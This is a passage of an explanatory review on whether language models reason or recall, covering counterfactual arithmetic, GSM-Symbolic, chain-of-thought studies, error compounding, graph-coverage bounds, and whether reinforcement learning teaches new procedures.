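| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 could name the next number in base 9 correctly 90% of the time, so misunderstanding the instruction explains only a small part of its drop in performance in that base. Familiarity probably matters as well, because GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10.

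The second column of the table is strong evidence that GPT-4 was not just recalling answers. There are more than 5,000 pairs of two-digit numbers in base 9, so 16 examples could cover very few of them. GPT-4 must already have had most of what it needed, but it could not reliably set up the procedure from the instruction alone.

Wu and colleagues also tested longer numbers. With four digits and no examples in the prompt, accuracy fell to 83.4% in base 10 and 14.6% in base 9. They interpret the slower decline in base 10 as a sign of memorisation. But GPT-4 seems unlikely to have memorised whole sums, since there are 81 million pairs of four-digit decimal numbers. A learned procedure that had received far more training in base 10 would explain the difference better.

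The researchers describe reasoning and reciting as ends of a continuum, partly because models that did better under the usual conventions generally did better under the altered ones too. They also point out that base 9 is not new and that their altered tasks may appear in training data. Even a perfect score would therefore show only that a model has a procedure general enough to cover the change, not that it constructed the procedure itself.

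Wu and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis, that people would cope with unfamiliar conventions if they had enough time to reason and revise.

### New numbers and irrelevant details in school problems

Most users are more likely to encounter a school math problem with new numbers than a sum in base 9. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from the GSM8K test into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also added clauses that required more work and, in a separate set, details that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. The table shows four of the 25 models.

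| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers generally lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some models had seen the original questions in training. Ivanova and colleagues objected that the significance test for these drops ignored the uncertainty in the score on the 100 original questions, and an updated version of *GSM-Symbolic* accepts that the drops are not significant under their assumptions. Either way, a model that solves 79% of the problems with new numbers is not mainly recalling answers.

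The drop from added clauses is larger. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, kept 94% of its accuracy when the first clause was added, 79% of the remaining accuracy when the second was added, and 69% of what then remained when the third was added. If every clause carried the same risk of error, these shares would be about equal. Mirzadeh and colleagues see the decline as evidence of pattern matching. But some clauses introduce a new kind of step, such as a discount that applies only above a certain total, so the later clauses may be harder.

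In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average, which doesn't affect the total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis anyway and answered 185, though their arithmetic was correct.

This is good evidence that the models associated certain phrases with certain operations. Showing Llama 3 8B eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant detail, made little difference. However, school problems rarely include numbers that don't matter, so a model can also learn that it should use every number. Some of the test questions encourage that assumption. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a careful reader might think the donation should affect the answer.

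### Training small models to control what is unfamiliar

Nobody outside the laboratories knows exactly which variations were in the training data for GPT-4 or o1-preview. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training small models from scratch on strings of letters. The models learned two operations. One shifted each letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR, and the other moved the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem required two operations in a row, and the models wrote out the intermediate string.

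The models got the whole chain right every time on combinations of operations from the training data. When the researchers withheld the combination that moves the first letter to the end twice, accuracy on it was 0.01%, although both operations appeared in the training data. The models wrote the intermediate steps correctly but gave the wrong final answer. Models trained on the two different operations in one order, then tested on the reverse order, wrote the wrong intermediate string but always reached the right answer, because the order doesn't affect the result. The written steps therefore did not determine the answers in the way they appeared to.

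Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, the range of problems that the training data covers. Their experiment shows convincingly that a model can learn two operations without learning to combine them freely, but it is weak evidence about models trained on the web. With only three combinations to learn, a small network had little need to store the two operations separately. The failure was also easy to repair, since the model generalised quickly with a share of new data as small as 0.015%.

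The researchers also prove a theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on new problems than on training problems. The limit depends on the distance between the distributions of training and new problems, which runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. Once the distance reaches 0.5, the theorem allows any error, so it doesn't predict failure on a combination entirely absent from training, where the distance is 1.

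### Puzzles of growing length

A second dispute in 2025 concerned length. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) tested models on four kinds of puzzle, making the puzzles larger step by step. It compared reasoning models with similar models that had no reasoning training, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero.

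One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The rules and method stay the same as the stack grows, but the number of moves increases. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) gives the shortest solution as 2ᴺ − 1 moves for N disks, and (N + 1)² − 1 moves for a puzzle about swapping two rows of N checkers. At N = 10, that is 1,023 moves for the disks and 120 for the checkers.

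Suppose a model knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi and gets each move right 99.9% of the time. It would complete a stack of 7 disks, which takes 127 moves, about 88% of the time. With 10 disks the figure is 36%, and with 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves, it is practically zero. A model's accuracy can therefore collapse even when it has the right procedure. But *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that the models wrote far fewer tokens once the puzzles became too hard, which a constant error rate does not explain.

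*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the original experiment did not separate reasoning from the ability to write out a long answer, since models can write only a limited number of tokens. It also points out that some of the puzzles had no solution, which *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* also reports. An author of the comment credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, but readers can check both objections themselves. The second objection invalidates the results on the impossible puzzles but doesn't affect those on the Tower of Hanoi, which has a solution at every size.

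The comment recommends letting models express a solution in other forms, to separate knowing a method from carrying it out. A short program that prints the moves would avoid the output limit. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could write that program from memory.

### Which gaps newer models have closed

In the planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues, the best model did almost as well with unfamiliar names as with familiar ones, and plans of a few hundred steps had become possible. The leading models tested in *AI-rithmetic*, however, still had trouble with longer arithmetic problems.

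By 2024, o1-preview had largely overcome the difficulty of added clauses in school problems, scoring between 92.7% and 95.4% at every level of difficulty. An irrelevant detail still reduced its accuracy to 77.4%. The planning and arithmetic tests did not include irrelevant details or changed number bases, so they give no direct evidence about whether newer models have overcome those two difficulties.

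### Carrying on after a wrong turn

In the kiwi problem, the steps after the mistaken subtraction all look correct. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of failure in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*. A model misjudges something early and continues with steps that follow from one another, so there is no contradiction to prompt a correction. They call this silent divergence and consider it the main way reasoning collapses in models without reasoning training.

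Several models from the Qwen family attempted 600 mathematics problems, mostly from competitions, eight times each. GPT-5, acting as judge, found signs of collapse in between 50% and 83% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the test. Those signs include repetition and drifting off topic, so the percentages do not measure only unnoticed early mistakes. The models found and corrected one of their own mistakes in under 1% of attempts.

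Reasoning models corrected themselves far more often. In 22% to 35% of those corrections, the model's output expressed doubt about an earlier step before any error was apparent. Only about a quarter of these doubts concerned a solution that was going wrong.

Kim and colleagues then tested whether expressing doubt helps a model recover from mistakes. They took wrong solutions by two Qwen models, cut them off partway, and added a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" before letting the model continue. The model reached the correct answer in around 15% of cases. Without an added phrase, it almost never recovered when a solution was cut off at 90% of its length. The phrase gives no information about the mistake, so in the cases where the model recovered, it already had the knowledge it needed.

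The reverse experiment had a larger effect. The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 800 of its own correct solutions, written without any expressions of doubt. The number of problems it solved on the 2024 AIME contest fell from 24 of 30 to 13. A model can therefore fail at a problem because it doesn't check its work, even if it has a suitable procedure.

The paper also offers a proof that occasional doubt eventually leads a model to the right answer. The proof assumes that each expression of doubt reduces the model's uncertainty about the answer by at least a minimum amount while much uncertainty remains, which is most of what needed proving. The experiments are better evidence, although they used standard mathematics problems and fairly small models, not deliberately altered tasks or the leading models of 2026.

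Kim and colleagues describe expressions of doubt as a habit of language that models can learn quickly. Fine-tuning on 800 solutions full of such expressions multiplied some models' AIME scores by up to 2.6, but made other models considerably worse. The models that improved had already given words like "wait" a reasonable probability before fine-tuning, so even the habit of checking seems to have built on something they had learned earlier.

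## How known steps combine into solutions never seen

A model can learn every step of a solution without seeing the whole solution. Wikipedia's article on France names the capital, and its article on Paris describes the climate, but articles on countries rarely describe the weather in their capitals. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) uses this example to explain why a chain of thought helps even though it adds no new facts. A model asked about the climate of France's capital can first write that the capital is Paris, which makes it easier to use what it learned from the article on Paris.

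### Learning from overlapping pieces

Prystawski and colleagues argue that people and language models both learn from local experience. People see what is nearby, and models train on documents that usually cover a few closely related things. Because these experiences overlap, a learner can connect two things it has never encountered together if it has encountered each of them with a third.

Suppose some texts mention A with B and others mention B with C, but none mention A with C. If A affects C only through B, then

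P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) P(B | A),

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. For example, if B is true 90% of the time when A is true, and C is true 80% of the time when B is true and 10% of the time when it is false, then C is true 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73% of the time when A is true. A model could learn the first three percentages from text and work out the 73% itself.

Prystawski and colleagues tested this with ten artificial worlds, each containing 100 variables that could be 0 or 1, some of which influenced others. For each world, they trained a small network on a million samples that each showed only a cluster of linked variables. They kept 25 strongly related pairs from ever appearing together. The networks estimated the relationships within these pairs more accurately if they first wrote values for variables in between, even when the networks chose those variables themselves.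 Writing values for irrelevant variables did not help.

The benefit of intermediate steps depended on the training data. They made little difference if each sample showed nearly all the variables. If the samples grouped variables that had little to do with each other, the networks couldn't learn reliable steps to combine. When the samples grouped closely related variables, a network that wrote intermediate steps closely matched the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens of training. A network that answered directly needed over three times as much training to do as well, even though its data included the pairs withheld from the first network.

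### Matching fragments of solutions

Dziri, Lu and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion the same year in *Faith and Fate* (2023). They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on long multiplication, on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and on choosing numbers from a list to get the highest sum without taking two adjacent ones. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and accuracy on all three tasks fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. After fine-tuning on about 1.8 million multiplications, GPT-3 was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on, but it failed on larger ones, even when the researchers trained it on every written step.

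To explain the models' successes, Dziri and colleagues broke solutions into fragments, each made up of an intermediate result and all the calculations that led to it. In multiplication and the number-choosing task, fragments of correct solutions appeared in the training data significantly more often than fragments of incorrect ones. The researchers concluded that the models matched pieces of familiar solutions and had not learned a general method.

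The correlation does not settle this, because a model that had learned single steps and could combine them freely would also do better on the steps it had practised most. The failure on larger problems is stronger evidence, because those problems only need more of the same steps. When models multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of the correct answers also came after at least one mistake in the written steps, so those answers did not follow from the work shown.

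Dziri and colleagues also prove that errors build up as steps multiply. Let sₙ be the chance that a model's result is right after n steps, p the chance that a step turns a right result into a wrong one, and r the greatest chance that a step turns a wrong result back into a right one. Then

sₙ ≤ (1 − p) sₙ₋₁ + r (1 − sₙ₋₁),

and over a long solution the upper limit on accuracy approaches r / (r + p). If p is 1% and the model recovers only by luck, with r at 0.01%, the limit is about 1%. But if the model could find and repair mistakes often enough to make r 9%, the limit would be 90%. The researchers assume that r is much smaller than p, which is reasonable for models that never check their work. It is less reasonable for reasoning models, which Kim and colleagues found correct themselves far more often.

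Later tests also found that accuracy falls with length, but not always in the way this argument predicts. *ZebraLogic* (2025), which used logic puzzles like those of Dziri and colleagues, reports that accuracy falls rapidly as complexity grows, even for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), GPT-4o Mini solved every algebra problem with a chain of up to four steps and none with five or more. The paper attributes such failures to compounding errors, but a model that always gets four steps right should usually get a fifth right too. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that its formula fitted the addition errors of two models but not those of Gemini Pro, perhaps because Gemini Pro used different methods for different lengths. When the prompt prescribed one method, the formula fitted all three models.

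The leading models that Corrêa and colleagues tested produced valid plans of more than 200 steps. To get all 200 steps right even half the time, a model can leave an error uncorrected in only about one step in 300. Dziri and colleagues described a real weakness in 2023 models, but their proof doesn't set a fixed limit on how long a correct solution from a later model can be.

### Solutions as paths through a graph

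*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) treats the two as ends of a spectrum. A model is closer to the step-by-step end when its next token depends on less of the preceding text.

Suppose the next token depends only on the last c tokens. We can draw a graph with a node for every context of c tokens and an arrow, or edge, for every step from one context to the next. If the tokens are letters and c is 2, writing C after AB leads from the node AB to the node BC. This is a de Bruijn graph. A chain of thought is a path through it from a starting node to an answer. Nadgir and colleagues remove any edges that would let a path loop, so every path ends.

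Training samples cover a path if every edge on it appears in at least one sample, even if no sample contains the whole path. Suppose each sample is a complete path and all paths are equally likely. The researchers prove that the expected number of samples needed to cover a fraction 1 − ε of all paths is at most

|E| / ε,

where |E| is the number of edges. The proof works because rare edges matter less. If an edge lies on a share q of the paths, the chance that t samples all miss it is (1 − q)ᵗ, and missing it leaves at most a share q of the paths uncovered. The expected uncovered share after t samples is therefore at most the sum of q(1 − q)ᵗ over all edges. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the uncovered share is still at least ε is no more than this sum divided by ε. Adding these chances over every t from zero upwards gives the expected number of samples. Each edge contributes exactly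 1/ε to the total, however rare it is, so the bound is |E| / ε.

### An example with ten layers

The bound holds for any graph without loops, so we can use a simpler one with ten layers of ten states, where every state leads to every state in the next layer. Each of the nine gaps between layers has 100 edges, for a total of 900. A path passes through one of ten states in each layer, so there are 10¹⁰ paths. The bound gives 900 / 0.05 = 18,000 samples to cover 95% of them, or fewer than two for every million paths.

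Even this is far more samples than the example needs. Each edge lies on 1% of the paths, so the expected share of paths left uncovered after t samples is at most 900 × 0.01 × 0.99ᵗ, which falls below 5% after 517 samples. The general bound is higher because it must also hold for graphs with very rare edges.

A model could store every edge it has seen in a table and look up each step of a solution. Every step would then be in the training data, so the model would only be retrieving steps. But after 18,000 samples, the chance that a randomly chosen path was itself in the training data is below two in a million, so the model could still produce solutions it has never seen.

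Ruis and colleagues used a generous standard for two-step sums, counting an answer as recalled if each step appeared somewhere in the training data. By that standard, every covered path in the example would be answer recall. But the sequence of nine steps is new, so procedure composition is the better description.

Gaps in the training data matter more as solutions get longer. If 1% of the edges were missing at random, about 9% of the paths in the example would be impossible. With 100 layers instead of ten, about 63% would be impossible. A model could therefore have learned nearly every step and still fail on most long problems.

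### Whether networks learn the paths

The theorem is about what the training data contain, but a network may not learn every edge it sees. Nadgir and colleagues trained networks with about 800,000 parameters on random paths through graphs of 18 different sizes. The number of samples needed to learn 95% of the paths grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of edges. For a graph with 900 edges, their fitted curve gives about 6,800 samples. They counted a path as learned if the network gave it more than a tenth of the probability it would have if all paths were equally likely. This is a lenient test, but some networks passed it after seeing one in every 100 billion paths.

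Another experiment supports the view that the networks stored individual steps. The researchers relabelled the tokens with a fixed code that changed every 4, 8 or 16 tokens. The networks needed more data as the number of visible edges grew, although the underlying graph was the same. A network that worked out the code would not have needed the extra data, so these networks seem to have learned the same step again under each new set of labels.

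Joining steps is harder when the network can't write out the intermediate results. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, trained small networks to apply two random lookup tables in a row and give only the final result. Accuracy on new combinations depended on how often the training data showed that two inputs were interchangeable, and a single demonstration was not enough in practice. A chain of thought reduced the amount of data needed but did not fully solve the problem when one input affected the result by two routes. The graph account may explain this, since a model that must reuse an early input cannot rely on the latest step alone.

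### Accuracy and robustness

Most real problems don't come with a short context containing everything needed for the next step, but a model can create one by writing out the problem as it stands after each step. Nadgir and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 50,000 equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. One version wrote the new equation after every operation, while another wrote only the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides". The first solved 97.3% of new problems and the second solved 58.7%, hardly better than the 56.4% for a model trained to answer without any steps.

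The researchers then gave each of the model's operations a 20% chance of being replaced with a random one, such as adding 5 to both sides. The random operation doesn't change the solution, but the model has to undo it. The version that wrote every equation now solved 333 of 1,000 problems, and the version that wrote only operations solved 473.

The second version was more robust largely because its answers depended less on its steps. Even without interference, 16.6% of its correct answers came after incorrect steps. The first version relied on the latest equation, so it carried mistakes forward. When the researchers inserted an equation from a different problem, it tended to solve that problem instead. As a compromise, the researchers recommend writing down the current state at moderate intervals.

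Writing more does not fully explain the gain. In a second task, models answered questions about who believed what in a story. Models that recorded the current situation after each event got 86.6% right. Models that repeated each event and described only the immediate change wrote nearly as much but got 43.8% right.

The graph theorems also predict that training on short paths can prepare a model for much longer ones. This was only partly true for equations. The version that wrote every equation stayed accurate on solutions of up to 12 operations, the longest in its training data, but got worse on longer ones.

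### Limiting how far back a model can look

Nadgir and colleagues tested whether larger models also work from recent text by restricting Qwen3-14B to the question and its most recent tokens. They used two mathematics tests, GSM8K and the harder MATH-500, and a set of graduate-level science questions, GPQA-Diamond. The table shows how many recent tokens the model needed to keep 75% of its normal accuracy.

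| Test | Recent tokens visible | Length of correct reasoning | Accuracy kept with random earlier tokens instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70 | over 992 tokens | 0% |
| MATH-500 | 400 | over 4,027 tokens | 2% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 900 | over 6,054 tokens | 27% |

This is good evidence that much of the reasoning is local, although the model could still see the question throughout. The comparison with random tokens is weaker evidence, because a model that can't see its last few words will struggle to write a coherent sentence.

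The result doesn't show that the bound explains how Qwen learned to reason. Even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 tokens, there are 10²¹⁰ possible contexts of 70 tokens. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones for the training data to contain them all. Qwen must therefore treat many different contexts as calling for the same step, such as dividing both sides by whatever number multiplies x. The graph account explains how steps combine once a model has them, but not how the model recognises a familiar step in unfamiliar text. Training text also isn't a uniform sample of solutions, so some steps will be much rarer than the bound assumes.

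### Choosing steps, noticing errors and finding new steps

A model can know which steps are valid without knowing which one to take. In the layered example, a billion paths lead from any starting state. If only one of them solves the problem, a model that picks valid steps at random will almost never find it. The synthetic experiments tested whether networks could reproduce valid paths, not whether they could find a path to a particular goal, so they don't answer Kambhampati's argument about search. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills, such as substituting into an equation, from routing, which determines what intermediate result to use next. Models need both, and Kong and colleagues report that reinforcement learning can help models recombine them.

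A model that relies on its latest step also needs a way to detect errors in that step. Showing it mistakes may not be enough to teach this. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes a failed attempt to teach the skill with artificial errors, including errors in four-digit multiplication that imitated those of trained models.

Finally, the graph account assumes the steps are already known. In the layered example, recombination cannot replace a missing edge that every solution needs. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) tested a case like this. Models practised basic skills, then tried to build a data structure that also required an unpractised skill, splitting a set of points along a chosen dimension. The basic skills did not transfer strongly to this task.

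It can be hard to tell whether a problem needs a new combination of steps or a new step. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen models on separate mathematical skills and found only limited success on problems that required combining them. In one example, a model is trained to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and the real roots of a polynomial. It is then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4, which is x² + 1. This divisor has no real roots, so comparing the real roots of the two polynomials would reveal nothing in common. The model would also need a way to find factors without real roots, or to extend the whole-number method to polynomials. Sun and colleagues excluded problems that a model could solve by applying the practised skills one after another, so a low score on their test doesn't show that models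 can't join known steps in a new order.

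## Whether reinforcement learning adds procedures or selects old ones

In *OMEGA*, Sun and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning. Accuracy often rose above 69% on the separate skills but stayed near zero in most settings that needed a new strategy. Other researchers report larger gains from the same kind of training. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model a procedure it did not learn in pretraining.

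### How rewards change a model

When a program can check the final answers, reinforcement learning makes the steps in correct solutions more likely. In GRPO, a common version, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and each solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

GRPO then scores each solution against the others for the same problem. A solution with reward r gets the score

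(r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If one of eight solutions is right, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The right solution scores about 2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, none is better than the rest, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

Reinforcement learning can seem only to select old procedures because it can reward only what the model writes, and what the model writes at the start of training depends on pretraining. If the model writes a solution 1% of the time, that solution appears in a group of eight samples only about 8% of the time.

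Repeated selection can still produce solutions that the original model would almost never have written. Suppose a problem needs two unusual steps, and the model takes each 1% of the time. If the choices are independent, it takes both in one attempt out of 10,000. Practice on easier problems that need only one of the steps might raise each rate to 50%, and the model would then take both 25% of the time.

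### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions is right. If each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, pass@k is 1% at k = 1, about 10% at k = 10 and about 92% at k = 256. A test with one attempt per problem would usually miss a procedure this rare.

Researchers don't know p, so they sample n solutions, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are right. They then calculate what share of all possible groups of k would include a right one:

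pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If one of four solutions is right, three of the six possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50%.

Training can raise pass@k at k = 1 and lower it at large k. Suppose training changes a model's success rate per attempt from 50% to 99% on problem A and from 1% to 0% on problem B. Average pass@k over the two problems rises from 25.5% to 49.5% at k = 1, but falls from about 96% to 50% at k = 256.

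### Base models with many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with versions that had also gone through reinforcement learning. The comparison used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on six mathematics tests. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models caught up and overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The pattern was similar for programming and mathematics problems with images, though those comparisons started from models that already had some fine-tuning.

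The researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
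| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate on a single attempt at the Omni-MATH problems, but by the end the model could solve about 43 fewer of them in 256 attempts. However, when Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, three of the trained models matched or slightly outperformed the base model on Omni-MATH with 256 attempts, and all six slightly outperformed it on MATH-500. The results are stronger evidence that training hardly widened the range of solvable problems than that it always narrows the range.

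The base and trained models also solved mostly the same problems. On the 2024 AIME contest, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 problems and no others. On part of LiveCodeBench, a trained model solved 20 problems, and the starting model had solved all but one of them.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. As further evidence, they measured how probable a trained model's solutions to two AIME problems were under a base model. The base model's perplexity, a measure based on the average loss per token, was about as low for these solutions as for the more probable of its own. But because perplexity is based on an average, it can be low even if a solution includes a step the base model would rarely take. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, a single token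 with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

### Lucky guesses and longer training

One objection is that large k rewards guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after the researchers removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had one for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six.

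Their standard for a valid chain seems to have been lenient. They print as correct a base-model solution to a problem about how many residents of a town own four particular things. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then calculates 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, and it reaches the right answer, 73. The method is sound, so the example still suggests that the base model had the procedure, but the answer was partly luck. Guessing can't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

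Another objection is that the training was too short. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would let a model overtake its base. Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion to Yue's in *ProRL* (2025), after prolonged reinforcement learning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that this longer training let a model solve new problems in tasks where its base model did badly, specifically puzzles made of letters arranged in two dimensions. It adds that such evidence often comes from large, mixed training sets, which makes it hard to tell why a model improved. The choice of task may matter as much as the length of training, since web text covers contest mathematics far better than letter puzzles.

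### Teaching two functions and testing their combination

To control what a model knew beforehand, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented functions that transform strings of letters. For example, if f reverses a string and g repeats it, then g(f(cat)) is "tactac". A blog analysis with the same title (2025) describes the two stages of training. The model first learned each function separately, with its definition in the prompt. Later prompts gave only a meaningless name such as func_16, so the model had to remember what the function did.

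Reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. When the training included problems with two functions, the model learned to solve combinations it had not practised, including chains of more than two functions. Next-token training on the same data did not have this effect. The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, as long as the model already knew the basic operations for it.

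The blog analysis also reports pass@k. For single functions, the untrained model caught up as k grew, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. For chains of three or more functions, the trained model kept a large lead even at high k. Yuan and colleagues argue that the earlier conclusion holds only for tasks the base model already does well.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to compose procedures, but not that it can teach a model to construct them, because the model already knew every function. The model had probably also seen nested function calls in ordinary code, so training may have only given it the habit of working from the inside out with functions it had to remember.

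*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a less favourable result. Its models worked on chains of small algebra problems in which each problem depended on the previous answer. If fine-tuning had included two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples it brought no improvement, although the models could do each part. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The difference may arise because Yuan and colleagues' models practised on pairs, whereas the models in this study started with chains of at least three parts and may have earned rewards too rarely to learn.

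Larger models benefit similarly from training on pairs of problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary mathematics problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next. Training on two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40.3% to 69.4% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58.5% to 78.4% for one with 30 billion. These figures are averages over eight attempts, so they don't show whether the original models could have solved the same problems with more tries.

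A model that solves longer problems may only have learned to write longer solutions. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) separates length from structure by representing each solution to a Countdown arithmetic puzzle as a tree. The tree for (a + b) × (c + d) is balanced, while the one for a − (b × (c + d)) leans to the right. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers and also produced tree shapes absent from training. They learned shallow, balanced trees first and remained unreliable on right-leaning ones.

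### Problems the starting model never solves

Sun, Cao and colleagues looked for a clear case of a procedure that a model had not already learned. They created a new programming language based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. A program can remove a colour from the front of the tape, add one to the end, and send the robot down different routes. In one family of problems, the program must accept only tapes containing a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

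A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test problems in this family in 128 attempts at each. If the problems are about equally hard, 12,800 failures suggest a success rate below about 0.02%. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because no attempt earned a reward.

The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. After about 100 steps this stopped helping, and the rate of complete solutions was still under 1%, so they returned to rewarding only complete solutions. Almost nothing changed for about another 450 steps. Then the success rate rose suddenly, and the trained model went on to solve the whole family of problems.

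This result supports the view that reinforcement learning adds procedures more strongly than the others do. The procedure may still have had familiar parts. Keeping track of how much of a pattern has appeared so far is a standard idea in computer science, and the model may have learned to express it in an unfamiliar language. Practice on a related family of pattern-matching problems also led to success, but practice on an equally hard family of number-comparison problems did not, which suggests that the model was adapting something specific.

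On a harder Manufactoria family, however, partial credit never led to a complete solution. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It learned to combine features it had practised separately, such as moving containers and gravity, and success on some combinations rose from near zero to 60–70%. Success stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising that special starting conditions make the motion repeat exactly. Combining simulation features mostly means joining pieces of code, which may be why the model did better on these combinations than on the mathematics in *OMEGA*.

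### Training just beyond what pretraining covered

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also controlled the pretraining in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained small models (100 million parameters) on artificial word problems that needed two to ten arithmetic operations. After reinforcement learning, they counted a solution as correct only if every step and the answer were right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

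On problems with up to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, which matches the findings of Yue and colleagues. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 by up to 42% on problems of that length and longer. Training on problems that were much too hard produced no such gain.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles the conflicting studies. Reinforcement learning sharpens skills that pretraining covered well, and it extends them when the training problems are slightly too hard for the model. The explanation fits most of the results above, but the longer problems used the same arithmetic operations as the shorter ones, so the experiment tests how well a model composes known steps at greater length.

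The same models also needed some earlier exposure to a problem's context. Pretraining included long problems set in one context and a varying share of two-operation problems set in another. When the second context made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the longer reasoning to it. A 1% share was enough for the models to succeed on problems of up to 20 operations.

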